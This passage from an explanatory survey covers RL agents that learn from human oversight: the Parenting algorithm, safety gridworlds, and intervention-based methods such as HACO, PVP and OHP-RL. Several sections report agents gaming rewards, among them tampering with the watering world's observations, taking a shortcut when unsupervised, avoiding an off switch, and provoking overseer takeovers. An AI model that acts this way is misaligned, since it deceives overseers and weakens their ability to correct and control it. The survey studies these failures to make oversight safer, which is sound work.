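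Suppose the policy gives the first action a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.2, and the overseer prefers the second. The predicted probability of that preference is 0.2 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.25, so the loss is −ln(0.25), or about 1.39. If the overseer had preferred the first action, the loss would have been −ln(0.75), or about 0.29. Training makes the second action more probable relative to the first. If it swaps their probabilities, the loss for the overseer's actual preference falls to about 0.29.

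The policy π(a|s) is also the human-response model, because it represents the probability that the overseer prefers action a to the alternatives. The agent has no reward model, so the shift ambiguity of learned rewards cannot arise. It also has no separate Blocker, so nothing checks its choices once it stops asking the overseer.

This can be dangerous in the gridworld example. The agent has four possible moves, and the two that the overseer did not judge might have probabilities of 0.1 each. Swapping the probabilities of the other two leaves these unchanged. If one of the unjudged moves leads into the water, the agent will take it on about one in ten of its unguided visits. Frye and Feige also add a training term that favours varied actions, which keeps the policy from becoming rigid but also helps unlikely actions keep some probability.

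### How the agent can outperform its overseer

An agent trained only on single actions is short-sighted, because at each step it does whatever the overseer would approve of. Frye and Feige address this with *maturation*, in which the overseer compares progressively longer clips.

The agent first trains a policy, π₁, on comparisons of one-step clips until the policy settles. It then copies π₁ into a new policy, π₂, and records two-step clips in which π₂ chooses the first action and π₁ the second. In three-step clips, π₃ chooses the first action, π₂ the second and π₁ the third. Each comparison trains only the newest policy, and only on the first action. People can judge when a policy has settled by tracking a numerical measure of performance. The agent never trains on this measure, so it has no incentive to exploit flaws in it.

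The grid of two rows and four columns, with the start and goal in the top corners, shows the effect. Suppose this time that the overseer would step down from any cell in the top row and then follow the bottom row to the goal. This route earns 45 points from the start, while walking straight along the top row earns 47.

The overseer judges a clip by the points earned in it plus the points the overseer could still earn by its own method from where the clip ends. The table gives these totals for clips that begin with a step right or a step down.

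| Clip length | One cell from the goal | Two cells from the goal | At the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | right 49, down 47 | right 46, down 46 | right 45, down 45 |
| 2 steps | right 49, down 47 | right 48, down 46 | right 45, down 45 |
| 3 steps | right 49, down 47 | right 48, down 46 | right 47, down 45 |

With one-step clips, the agent learns to step right only when it is next to the goal. One cell further back, a step right looks no better than a step down, because the overseer would go down from the next cell. In a two-step clip, π₁ takes the second step into the goal, so the overseer can see the benefit of stepping right. With three-step clips, the overseer also prefers going right from the starting cell, and the agent learns a route that the overseer would not have taken.

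Frye and Feige use chess to explain why the earlier policies must choose the later actions. Suppose the overseer can see only one move ahead, and π₂ has learned to look two moves ahead. If π₂ also chose the second move of a two-move clip, it might play a move that prepares a checkmate after the clip ends. The overseer would not see the point of that move and might reject the clip. So π₁ chooses the second move instead, because the overseer can see the merit of its choice.

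### Why maturation is a form of value iteration

*Value iteration* is a standard algorithm for finding the best policy. It repeatedly sets each state's value to the highest sum of immediate reward and next-state value achievable with any action. Frye and Feige prove that maturation does the same thing under ideal conditions.

The proof relies on their assumption that the overseer judges clips by their advantage over the overseer's own policy. Let V_p(s) be the value of state s under that policy. If chance plays no part in the environment, the advantage of an action is r + V_p(s′) − V_p(s), where r is its reward and s′ is the next state. Adding this up over a clip of T steps cancels the values in the middle and leaves

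r₀ + … + r_{T−1} + V_p(s_T) − V_p(s₀)

Two clips that start in the same state have the same V_p(s₀), so the overseer's choice depends only on the rewards and the final state. The proof then goes one clip length at a time:

- One-step clips train π₁ to maximise r₀ + V_p(s₁). Call the highest total V₁(s₀).
- In two-step clips, π₁ chooses the second action, so r₁ + V_p(s₂) equals V₁(s₁). The comparisons therefore train π₂ to maximise r₀ + V₁(s₁). Call the highest total V₂(s₀).
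- In clips of T steps, the earlier policies choose every action after the first, so the rest of the clip is worth V_{T−1}(s₁). The comparisons train π_T to maximise r₀ + V_{T−1}(s₁).

This gives the update rule of value iteration:

V_T(s₀) = max over a₀ of [r₀ + V_{T−1}(s₁)]

The usual algorithm can start from any values, and maturation starts from the overseer's. V₁ can't be lower than V_p, because the overseer's own action is always one of the options. For the same reason, no later stage lowers the values. They approach the best possible values as the clips get longer.

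The argument requires all of the following:

- The environment is deterministic.
- The overseer judges by total advantage, and makes no mistakes about either the rewards in a clip or the value of its final state.
- The overseer keeps the same policy in mind throughout.
- The clips in a pair start in the same state, or in states similar enough for V_p(s₀) to cancel.
- Each policy converges in every relevant state before the next stage begins, which also means that the agent has tried every action that might be best.

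The condition about mistakes is probably the hardest to meet. Suppose the overseer cannot tell two clips apart when their totals differ by less than ε. At each stage, the agent may then settle on an action up to ε worse than the best one, and these losses can add up to Tε after T stages. If ε is half a point, the loss over four stages could reach two points. This is a worst case, but ε probably grows with clip length because the overseer has more events to weigh.

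Guidance may also work against maturation. An overseer answering a guidance query sees only the next action, so the answer reflects the one-step view even when the agent has matured well beyond it. In the example above, the overseer would tell an agent at the start that right and down are equally good. Such queries should be rare once the agent has matured, because it will be familiar with most places.

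### The test worlds

Frye and Feige ran their experiments in five of the gridworlds that Leike and colleagues designed. The full suite covers eight safety problems. In four of them, the visible reward leaves out something the designers want. In the other four, the reward is correct, but earning it involves a difficulty such as avoiding accidents or coping with changed surroundings.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. In the worlds with a faulty reward, the agents mostly learned to collect it at the expense of the hidden score. In the island world, both found the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. Leike and colleagues regard these worlds as minimal checks that can reveal a problem but can't prove its absence. They also prohibit human feedback on the agent's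 behaviour in the world used for the final evaluation.

In most of the Parenting experiments, the agent had already learned to solve harmless mazes by ordinary reinforcement learning. This training continued alongside the human feedback so that the agent would not forget how to solve them. The island experiment was an exception because it was meant to count the accidents of an agent that starts with no knowledge.

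### Guidance and deaths on the island

On the island, the agent received +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the water, which ended the episode. Frye and Feige trained agents from scratch 1,000 times with each of four methods, each time until the agent had learned the best route. The table gives the averages per training run.

| Method | Guidance setting p | Deaths | Guidance queries | Comparison queries |
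|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | none | 2,300 | none | none |
| Comparisons only | none | 47 | none | 51 |
| Parenting, less cautious | 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Parenting, cautious | 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The comparison-only agent and the cautious Parenting agent needed almost the same number of answers, 51 and 49, but the comparison-only agent died about 80 times as often. Both trained on their answers with the same loss function. The main difference is that an agent receives guidance before it acts, but can learn from a comparison that the water is dangerous only after it has recorded a clip of itself falling in. The less cautious agent needed the fewest answers, 31, but died about 14 more times than the cautious one.

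Guidance also reduced the need for comparisons, though the table overstates this effect. The comparisons-only agent recorded clips five times as often as the Parenting agents and asked about them twice as often, so these settings explain part of the fall from 51 comparisons to 6. They don't explain the fall from 6 to 0, because the two Parenting agents differed only in p. That fall is partly because an agent that asks for guidance at nearly every step has few chances to record a clip. The rest is presumably because guidance had already taught the policy what the comparisons would have added.

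The cautious agent made no comparisons, so its result is evidence for combining guidance with direct policy learning, but it doesn't show that adding comparisons helps.

The perfect overseer contributed knowledge of the best route as well as safety. All the clips in this test were one step long, and by the value-iteration argument, one-step clips can improve on the overseer's policy by only one step. The agent could therefore reach the best route only if the overseer's judgements already favoured the best action everywhere that mattered. The ordinary agent had to discover the route by itself. The experiment therefore measures how safely an overseer who already knows the best route can teach it to an agent.

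### A re-implementation by another group

*How to Train Your Agent* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2022) tested Parenting on a modified version of the island. Over 1,000 trials with p at 0.95, Parenting agents died 0.07 times on average before they found the best route, and needed about 26 guidance queries and 1.3 comparisons. This supports the finding that frequent guidance nearly eliminates deaths. A Q-learning agent died at least 20 times on the same modified island. The 2,300 deaths in the original test may therefore partly reflect an inefficient baseline, although the worlds differ and the figures are not directly comparable.

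JPAL-HA builds on Parenting and asks the overseer for a reason as well as a preference. When Parenting stores a clear preference, it gives the chosen action a label of 1, whether the other action was fatal or only a little slow. JPAL-HA uses 1 when the overseer warns that the rejected action is deadly, and 0.75 for an ordinary preference. The loss for a label of 0.75 is lowest when the chosen action is three times as probable as the other, while a label of 1 makes training keep pushing the deadly action's probability, relative to the chosen action's, towards zero.

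After a warning, the JPAL-HA agent also asks about other actions it could have taken, so that it learns more about the danger without returning to it. Reasons alone lowered the average number of deaths from 0.07 to 0.04, and adding these hypothetical questions lowered it to 0.02. Guidance queries rose from 26 to 31 with reasons alone but fell back to 26 with both. The overseer's answers can therefore prevent more deaths if they distinguish danger from inefficiency, although the average was already low.

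### The off switch and the absent supervisor

In the off-switch world, the agent's path crosses a cell that has a 50% chance of freezing it for the rest of the episode. A button removes this risk but lies off the direct path. Frye and Feige trained agents with 50 queries in this world, and in 100 trials the agents' preferred route never included the button. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

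The lack of a programmed reward helps here, but the result depends on the overseer's judgement. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, the route with the button earns 38 points, while the direct route earns 42 if nothing stops the agent. A frozen agent loses a point on each of an episode's 100 steps, so the direct route averages (42 − 100) / 2 = −29 points. An overseer who judged by average points would teach the agent to press the button. Frye and Feige assume that a parent would never favour a clip in which the agent avoids human interruption. They also tested the agent in the world where it had received feedback, which breaks Leike and colleagues' rule.

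Good behaviour in this world is also hard to interpret. Çağatan and Zhao found that the language model Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a hidden score of 41 there because it mistook the interruption cell for an item to collect. It walked onto the cell and, after the interruption, concluded that it had picked up the item.

The absent-supervisor test does follow the rule. Frye and Feige trained agents with 50 queries in the version where a supervisor punishes the forbidden shortcut, then removed the supervisor and gave no more feedback. No agent preferred the shortcut in 100 trials. The agent still took the best route in 96 of them and ran into a wall in the other four.

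A Parenting agent receives no signal while the supervisor is away, so it cannot learn that the shortcut is advantageous. The remaining difficulty is distribution shift. Coloured bars at the sides of the grid show that the supervisor is present, and removing them changes the input to the policy network. This change is probably why the four agents got stuck. A more capable agent might infer more from a supervisor's absence than this small network could.

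Frye and Feige say that Parenting needs no tuning for each problem, because its settings affect how fast the agent learns and how often it makes mistakes, but not the policy it eventually learns. However, they changed one setting for this test. The policy network has one part that takes only the neighbouring cells as input and another that takes the whole grid, and they made the agent rely less on the first. They do not report how the agent performed without this change.

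### Maturation in the watering world

In the watering world, the agent waters dry plants by walking onto them, and each watered plant has a 5% chance of drying out at every step. The world also contains a bucket, and stepping into it makes every plant look watered. An agent rewarded for each plant that looks watered will therefore stay in the bucket.

Parenting agents have no such reward, and the overseer never prefers a clip in which the agent steps into the bucket. This assumes the overseer can see the real plants. If the clips came from the agent's own corrupted camera, a human overseer might also see a healthy garden and approve. Leike and colleagues warn that altered observations can remain a problem for agents that learn their reward from people. Choosing actions directly from the overseer's preferences doesn't remove it.

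Frye and Feige used this world to test maturation because its 13 plants, each either wet or dry, have 2¹³ (8,192) possible combinations. The overseer's strategy was to walk clockwise around the garden, which works well in the long run but poorly in episodes of ten steps. They trained the agent on 1,000 queries for each clip length from one to four, and repeated the experiment three times.

The overseer's strategy watered about two plants per episode. With longer clips, the agent improved until it performed nearly as well as an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning in a garden without the bucket, where it could not cheat. That agent watered more than five plants per episode. The proof assumes a deterministic world, but the plants dry out at random, so the result supports the theory even outside its strict conditions.

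Maturation needed 4,000 queries for a ten-step task in a small garden, far more than the island test. Christiano and colleagues measured three to five seconds per comparison. At that rate, a person would take between 3.3 and 5.6 hours to answer 4,000 queries, and longer clips would probably take more time. In the blog post accompanying the paper, Faculty lists the efficient use of human input among the questions still to test.

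### Do the lessons carry over to new worlds?

The last experiment used variations of the world in which the agent can push a box irreversibly into a corner. Frye and Feige randomly generated 50 grids that the agent could solve only by moving a box, leaving out any that the maze training had already taught it to solve. They set aside ten grids for testing and used up to 40 others for earlier training. They counted the queries an agent needed to learn the best behaviour in all ten test grids, across 10,000 trials for each amount of earlier training.

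Agents that had received lessons in 20 other grids needed fewer queries than agents without any, and those with lessons in 40 needed fewer still. The policy had therefore learned something general about boxes rather than only memorising routes. A manufacturer could similarly train a household robot in many real or simulated homes, so that each customer would have less to teach it. But the experiment does not show how safely an agent behaves in a new grid before anyone answers its queries, and all 50 grids presented the same kind of danger.

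### Would Parenting work with human overseers?

No published study seems to have tested the whole algorithm, including maturation, with human overseers. In the nearest test, Kazantzidis and colleagues had eight people use JPAL-HA to train a small mobile robot on a physical copy of the island, answering its questions through a keyboard. Training took about five minutes on average. On a computer alone, the fastest person answered all 27 questions in 2 minutes and 40 seconds, or about six seconds each. This shows that people can answer guidance queries quickly when there are four possible moves and a clear danger.

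The algorithm would need changes to work in more complex settings. If the agent sees through a camera, it may never receive exactly the same image twice. Its familiarity would then stay at 0, so it would ask for guidance at every step, and it would never find two clips with the same starting state. Frye and Feige suggest using a neural network to judge how new a situation is. They also say that the agent should offer choices a person can understand, perhaps as short video forecasts, since few people could choose between two patterns of motor commands. Their experiments didn't include either change.

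Human overseers also make mistakes. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* tests how false alarms affect a language-model agent that writes its own safety rules after receiving warnings. When half of the harmless steps also triggered a warning, the average hidden score across five gridworlds fell by only 15%. But in the absent-supervisor world, false warnings on a fifth of the harmless steps reduced the score from 41 to 17, which is what an agent earns by taking the shortcut unobserved. This agent knew that some warnings might be false and could look for patterns across episodes. The experiment also didn't test missed dangers, which would probably do more harm to a Parenting agent because it carries out whatever the overseer approves.

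Better evidence on human judgement comes from a driving game. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), two people judged the same 600 pairs of clips. Among the pairs that both answered, they disagreed on about 2% when at least one clip showed the car in an unsafe state, such as driving on the grass, and on about 23% when both clips were safe. For 35% of all the pairs, at least one person skipped the comparison because the case was debatable or the simulated images contained errors. Skipping is harder during a guidance query, when the agent is waiting for an answer.

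The researchers also deliberately changed some answers and retrained the system. With 60% of the answers about safe pairs wrong, the car drove somewhat worse but stayed on the road. Errors about unsafe pairs did much more damage, and the system failed when more than 15% of those answers were wrong. The driving system learns a reward model and gives less weight to preferences between safe clips, so Parenting might tolerate a different amount of error.

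These results are more encouraging for guidance than for maturation. Guidance mostly requires people to recognise danger, and the two judges nearly always agreed about that. Maturation would require people to choose between safe clips that differ only in how well the agent performs, and the judges often disagreed about such clips. The clips would also become longer at every stage.

Kazantzidis and colleagues have since moved away from this kind of oversight. They list Parenting and their own JPAL-HA among methods that struggle to scale and generalise because a person has to oversee the agent while it learns. In their newer system, a person drives in a simulator learned from recordings of real driving, then compares clips of the simulated drives. The clips can show crashes without any real ones happening, so the agent doesn't need guidance to keep it safe during training. However, someone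 has to record enough real driving first. The main version of the game used 600 recorded episodes, and with only ten the car could barely drive.

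## Can an intervention be read as a comparison?

When an overseer replaces an agent's action B with action A, they show that they prefer A in that situation. The agent can therefore learn from the intervention as if it were a comparison, and nobody has to review clips afterwards. Agents trained this way have learned to drive in a simulator with less human control than earlier methods needed, and a robot arm has learned a task on which older methods mostly failed. But the preferences worked poorly on their own, so the agents also needed corrections to imitate, a reward for finishing the task, or a policy that already worked fairly well.

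### What a correction tells the agent

Suppose a robot arm is about to hit a bell from the side, and the overseer lifts it so that it can press the bell from above. An imitation learner treats the lift as the right action, whereas a learner that treats it as a comparison assumes only that lifting was better than carrying on. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, likewise describes a correction as a more acceptable alternative that need not be what the person wants most.

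Wang tested how much information these comparisons contain, using 876 corrections from 120 people who had supervised a robot arm. Wang trained a value function to score each corrected path above the path the robot had planned, then used it to infer which point in the workspace the robot was supposed to reach. The mismatch between the inferred and true goals was 0.70 when the two paths were compared as wholes, but 0.07 when they were matched at 30 points and compared point by point, where 0 is a perfect match. Wang did not use the learned values to train a robot.

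The assumption fails when the overseer's action is no better than the agent's. *Q-OIL* reports that people's corrections did not consistently move the robot to states with a higher estimated value, and that they were worse than people's full demonstrations. By the end of training, the robot's own actions scored at least as high as the corrections. Sometimes the robot had settled on a different strategy, such as grasping an object from the other side. A comparison that was correct when the overseer intervened can therefore become wrong later in training.

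The overseer may also react late. By the time they take over, the agent may already be steering back to safety, and the program then records a good action as the rejected one. During the takeover, the overseer usually can't see what the agent proposes, so the program may record proposals as rejected that the overseer would have accepted.

An overseer may also make a correction only to avoid danger. A driver who brakes prefers braking to hitting the car in front, but doesn't necessarily want to drive slowly. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) reports that overseers typically slowed the car down to rescue it. The agents learned to drive slowly and to give way too often at intersections. Each comparison may have been correct in the situation where the overseer made it, but the agents applied the preference too widely.

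### Writing preferences into value estimates: HACO and PVP

Li and colleagues call their method HACO (Human-AI Copilot Optimization). The agent receives no task reward. It learns action values from interventions, and for each one, training reduces the difference

Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h)

Here a_n is the agent's proposed action and a_h is the overseer's. Training raises the value of the overseer's action relative to the agent's. An ordinary value update without a reward term passes these values back to earlier steps.

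This creates a loophole. Human actions have high values, so the agent can benefit from provoking a takeover. When Li and colleagues trained an agent without a safeguard, it drove straight at the edge of the road, and it never reached its destination when driving alone. HACO therefore adds a penalty on the first step of each takeover:

penalty = 1 − cosine similarity of a_n and a_h

Each action combines steering and acceleration, so it can be drawn as an arrow. The penalty is 0 if the agent's and overseer's arrows point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. An agent that was already braking when the overseer braked receives almost no penalty. With a flat penalty of 1 for every takeover, the agent learned to stay at its starting point, probably because it had been penalized for good actions when the overseer intervened late.

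Training with HACO took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, with a person in control for about 8,300 of those steps. The agent then reached its destination in 83% of drives on new roads. The best ordinary reinforcement learning agent succeeded in 82%, but it needed a million training steps and had nearly 2,800 safety violations during training, compared with about 30 for HACO.

*Proxy value propagation*, or PVP, gives the two actions fixed target values. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, train the value estimates to minimise

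[Q(s, a_h) − 1]² + [Q(s, a_n) + 1]²

The overseer's action should have a value of +1 and the agent's −1, which stops the values from growing without limit. The usual update then spreads these values to earlier steps. With a discount of 0.9, a step that leads to a state with a +1 action gets a value of 0.9, and the step before it gets 0.81.

Using rewards of +1 for the overseer's action and −1 for the rejected action instead would leave the second reward unused, because a value update requires the next state and the rejected action never happened. When Peng and colleagues tried this, the agent learned nothing useful. It could collect the most reward by misbehaving constantly so that the overseer stayed in control.

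In a driving test with keyboard controls, PVP agents reached their destination in 86% of drives after 40,000 steps, but in only 22% without the spreading of values. HACO agents succeeded in 14% of drives in the same test, compared with 83% in the original HACO paper. Part of this gap may be because the overseers in that paper used a steering wheel, and because neither paper's human experiments could be repeated many times.

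People also have to be able to follow what the agent is doing. PVP agents always take their highest-valued action. In a second simulator, success fell from 73% to 20% when the researchers made the agent's choices partly random, and the overseers said sudden swerves were hard to respond to.

Spreading values can give a high value to a mistake. In the example above, the last step before the intervention gets a value of 0.9 even if that step made the intervention necessary. *Q-OIL* describes the same problem for its own method, which gives human actions a bonus, and avoids it by keeping two sets of value estimates. The first set includes the bonus and guides the policy. The second includes only the task reward, and both sets use the second to estimate the value of the next state, so the bonus stays with the corrected step.

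Two later methods, Predictive Preference Learning and OHP-RL, avoid the problem by applying the preference directly to the policy.

### Copying a correction to predicted states

An agent that makes a mistake will often repeat it over the next few steps, so the overseer has to keep correcting it. Because a careful overseer steps in early, the agent also gets no corrections in the most dangerous states. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) addresses both problems by applying each correction to states the agent has not yet reached.

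In the driving task, the method works as follows:

1. Every ten steps, or once a second, the program predicts where the car will go over the next ten steps if the agent keeps repeating its proposed action.
2. It draws this path on the screen, in green if the path is safe and in red if it leads to a collision. The overseer decides whether to take over for those ten steps.
3. At each step under human control, the agent still proposes an action, a_n, and the program predicts the next L states that repeating this action would lead to.
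4. The program stores the overseer's action, a_h, as a demonstration for the current state. It also stores the comparison "a_h is better than a_n" for the current state and for each of the L predicted states.

If L is 4, each human-controlled step produces five comparisons. Suppose the car is drifting towards a parked van on the right and the overseer steers left. Each predicted state is closer to the van than the last, and the program labels the same steering as better than drifting in all of them. This is plausible for a few tenths of a second, but further ahead the overseer would probably steer harder or brake.

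The policy learns by minimising a loss with two parts:

−log σ(β [log π(a_h|s̃) − log π(a_n|s̃)]) − log π(a_h|s)

The first part of the loss covers the comparisons, in both current and predicted states s̃, and the second covers the demonstrations. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability, and Cai and colleagues set β to 0.1. If β were 1, the first part would be the loss used in the Parenting algorithm. The smaller β weakens the predicted preferences, so training keeps pushing the probabilities of the two actions further apart.

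### Coverage against label accuracy

The choice of L involves a trade-off, which Cai and colleagues express as a bound. The agent's expected return falls short of the overseer's by at most a constant times

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

- ε measures how much worse the agent's policy fits the comparisons than the overseer's own policy does.
- δ_pref measures the error in the labels, meaning how far the copied pairs of actions differ from those that the overseer and agent would really choose in the predicted states.
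- δ_dist measures the difference between the states in the comparisons and the states that the agent visits when it acts alone.

A larger L covers more of the states the agent is heading for, which reduces δ_dist. But it also applies each correction further from where the overseer made it, which increases δ_pref.

The bound explains the trade-off but is too loose to use for choosing L, so a designer has to find the best L by experiment. In the bound's full form, with β at 0.1 and the other two errors at zero, a δ_pref of only 0.05 allows a shortfall about 90% as large as the maximum possible under the theorem's assumptions. This holds even if neither policy makes any action more than 2.7 times as probable as another.

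In the driving task, success rose as L increased from 2 to 4 (0.4 seconds ahead), then declined as the copied labels became less accurate. With L between 3 and 5, agents trained for 10,000 steps did better than PVP agents trained for 15,000. Cai and colleagues used L = 6 for a simulated task in which a robot arm places a metal ring over a peg.

### Results with people and with a simulated expert

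Five university students took part in the human experiments. All had driving licences and video game experience, and they practised until they had completed ten successful runs in a row. After 10,000 training steps, which took about 12 minutes, agents trained by Predictive Preference Learning succeeded in 76% of test drives, compared with 46% for PVP and 11% for HACO. The human drivers succeeded 95% of the time. People controlled the car for 2,900 steps with Predictive Preference Learning, 4,900 with PVP and 6,300 with HACO.

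The predicted path on the screen may have helped people intervene at better moments, so the human results alone don't show how much the learning rule contributed. Tests with a neural network as the overseer are more informative, because the network used the same forecast to decide when to take over, whichever method it was training. Predictive Preference Learning reached 80% after 6,000 steps, while PVP reached 56% after 10,000.

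The advantage was smaller on the ring task, where the expert succeeded only 60% of the time. The new method reached 51% and PVP 35%, each with about 48,000 expert-controlled steps. In a simulated table-wiping task, the new method reached 80% with 200 expert-controlled steps, and PVP reached 58% with 2,300.

Cai and colleagues also used the neural-network expert to test which parts of the driving method mattered. The table gives success rates after 10,000 steps.

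| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81% |
| Imitation of the corrections, without comparisons | 42% |
| Comparisons, without imitation | 4% |
| Imitation of the copied corrections | 36% |
| Comparisons with a random action in place of the expert's | 45% |
| Comparisons with a random action in place of the agent's | 38% |

Imitating the copied corrections was no better than imitating only the original ones, but using the copies in comparisons nearly doubled the success rate. This result is the strongest evidence in these experiments for treating corrections as comparisons. The expert's earlier action is probably not the right one to imitate in a predicted state, but it may still be better than the agent's, which is all a comparison requires.

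Without imitation, however, the agent almost never succeeded. It can satisfy a comparison by making the rejected action very unlikely, without learning what to do instead. The expert also had to control the car for 5,800 steps in that test, compared with 1,800 for the full method.

The forecast does not have to be precise. A simple model of the car's motion, which assumed all other traffic stood still, gave 78% success instead of 81%. In the driving and wiping tasks, the method still beat the alternatives when the researchers added random errors up to a quarter the size of the predicted state.

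### Comparing planned movements on a real robot

Cai and colleagues tested their method only in simulation. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a real robot arm. The overseer wears a headset that shows the arm's planned movement for the next 1.5 seconds as a path in the room. The robot keeps making new plans while the overseer is in control, and the headset displays them.

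If the overseer keeps control, the program treats the displayed plan as rejected and pairs it with the movement the arm made from the same position over the same length of time. When the overseer lets go, the program treats the latest plan as accepted and leaves it out of the comparisons. The overseer has therefore had a chance to see every plan that counts as rejected, and the program does not have to copy an old correction to a new state.

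The researchers collected corrections with and without the headset and used them for both imitation and comparison. The table gives the average success rate over four tasks, with 25 attempts per task. Each policy learned from five episodes of corrections as well as its original demonstrations.

| Corrections | Used for imitation | Used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Without a preview | 37% | 31% |
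| With a preview | 40% | 54% |
| Three episodes without, two with | 52% | 12% |

Comparison worked better than imitation only when the overseer had seen the plans. Without a preview, the overseer mostly reacted to errors that had happened or were about to happen, and the program treated the overseer as having rejected plans they had never seen.

Mixing the two kinds of correction gave the best results for imitation and the worst for comparison. Jiang and colleagues do not explain why. The pairs may have contradicted each other, since backing away from an object is right after a failed grasp but wrong during a good approach. They tested only one such mixture, so the poor result for comparison may be partly due to those particular episodes.

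The preview also changed what policies learned by imitation. Across 120 successful attempts, policies that imitated corrections made without a preview performed 214 unnecessary recovery movements, such as correcting an error that hadn't occurred, compared with 21 for policies that imitated corrections made with one.

### OHP-RL: learning where preferences should count

OHP-RL (Online Human Preference as Guidance in Reinforcement Learning), introduced in May 2026, combines preferences with a task reward. The robot receives a reward of 1 when it finishes the task, and its value estimates learn only from actions that it or the overseer carried out. The program also stores the action that each intervention replaced. The policy then minimises an additional term:

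g(s) × (‖a − a_h‖ − ‖a − a_n‖)

Here a is the action the policy would now choose, a_h is the overseer's action, a_n is the rejected action, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two actions. The *gate* g(s) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the preference counts in state s.

Suppose actions are one-dimensional, the rejected action is 0 and the overseer's is 1. The part in brackets is 1 if the policy chooses 0, 0 if it chooses 0.5, and −1 if it chooses 1 or more. The preference therefore pushes the robot up to the overseer's correction but has no effect beyond it, where the task reward has to determine the action. Imitation learning would pull a robot that chose 2 back to 1.

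The gate is a small neural network that learns from two sources. In states where the overseer intervened, its target is

σ(Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, a))

The target is 0.5 when the overseer's action and the policy's current action have the same estimated value, and it falls as the policy improves. This reduces the influence of outdated comparisons. In states from the robot's unassisted practice, training pushes the gate towards 0.

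The first source alone cannot turn the preference off. Success is worth 1, so the two values should differ by at most about 1, which keeps the target between 0.27 and 0.73. The gate can fall below 0.27 only because the robot also passes through similar states without help.

*OHP-RL* compares its method with several others on a real robot arm. HIL-SERL uses corrections as extra experience for reinforcement learning, and SiLRI imitates them more closely where people act consistently. The researchers also tested a version of PVP that they adapted to use the task reward. The table gives each method's success rate after training, without human help.

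| Task | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | Adapted PVP | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell from above | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pushing a ball | 36% | 46% | 32% | 70% |
| Moving a sandbag | 16% | 66% | 34% | 68% |

OHP-RL was clearly better than SiLRI only at pushing the ball, though it took longer there (6.3 seconds versus 4.5). The two were practically equal on the other tasks. HACO, which has no task reward, succeeded in 0%, 6% and 4% of attempts. HIL-SERL again did much worse than in its own paper. Differences between operators may be part of the reason, since Zhao and colleagues had found HIL-SERL's learning especially sensitive to when people intervene.

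On the bell task, OHP-RL succeeded every time, but its success rate fell to 76% when the researchers fixed the gate at 0.5 everywhere. When they trained the gate but always set its target to 0.5 in intervention states, the robot still succeeded every time, though it took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. So the comparison of values made the robot faster but was not necessary for success. Pushing the gate towards 0 in states where the robot managed without help was probably more important. The bell was the easiest of the three tasks, and the value comparison might matter more on a harder one.

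Another experiment tested the retreat-to-safety problem on the sandbag task. The overseer normally moved the arm towards a good path, but in the coarser version only moved it away from danger. Success fell from 68% to 52% for OHP-RL and from 66% to 30% for SiLRI. The one-dimensional example suggests why OHP-RL's success fell less. A retreat is a poor action to imitate, but it is usually better than the dangerous action it replaces, so the comparison remains true.

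### What preferences need alongside them

Predictive Preference Learning uses no task reward, so it can be used where nobody can write a rule for success. It relies on imitation, and its bound measures how closely the agent approaches the overseer's performance. Cai and colleagues assume that the overseer always knows the best correction. OHP-RL does not assume this, and its reward lets the robot improve on the corrections, as in HIL-SERL. But OHP-RL needs a way to recognise success, and the robot learned less reliably on tasks where success was hard to see.

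Both methods did badly when only preferences guided the policy. Predictive Preference Learning fell to 4% without imitation, and OHP-RL fell to 34% when its policy no longer learned from the task reward. From a comparison, the agent can learn which way to move from a bad action but not where to stop. It learns where to stop from imitation in Predictive Preference Learning and from the reward in OHP-RL.

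The other parts also did much worse without preferences. Imitation alone reached 42% in the driving task. *OHP-RL* does not test its own method without the preference term, but HIL-SERL, which is similar to that method without the term, reached only 36% and 16% on the two harder robot tasks.

Adding a reward to a preference method does not always help. When Peng and colleagues gave PVP the simulator's reward, success fell from 86% to 76% in one driving simulator and from 73% to 47% in another, though they ran the versions with a reward at most a few times. They suggest that the reward may not have matched what people wanted. *OHP-RL* suggests another possible cause, that PVP distorts both preferences and rewards by mixing them in the same value estimates. No experiment has distinguished between these explanations.

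A trained policy can also replace the reward. *PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) leaves a robot's existing policy unchanged and trains a separate model to score overseers' movements above those the policy would have made from the same starting state. While the robot acts, this model nudges each planned movement towards a higher score. A penalty during training keeps the nudges small near movements from expert demonstrations, much as OHP-RL's gate limits preferences in states where the robot needs no help.

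The researchers used 50 episodes per task, each with two to five seconds of human control. On four tasks that involved plugging in connectors, the average success rate rose from 69% to 90.5%. Retraining the policy to imitate the same interventions gave 84.5%. The comparisons are not exact because the two movements share only their starting state. After the first step, the overseer is responding to a situation that the robot's own movement would not have produced. Each segment lasts only a third of a second, which limits the difference. The robot also already succeeded at these tasks more often than not, so the preferences only had to refine its skill.

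## Can a model of the overseer stand in for the overseer?

A model can stand in for the overseer for a limited time, in situations like those the overseer has judged. Game-playing agents have trained for 50 minutes on a reward learned from people, after those people had left. Agents whose reward combined feedback from 50 people beat agents trained on a reward that experts had designed. But such models predict people's behaviour only roughly and copy their mistakes, and an agent that trains against one for long enough can score well without behaving well. People can also be poor overseers. In one test with a coding agent, human approvers caught 14% of dangerous commands, while a classifier caught 89%.

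### What the models predict and how agents use them

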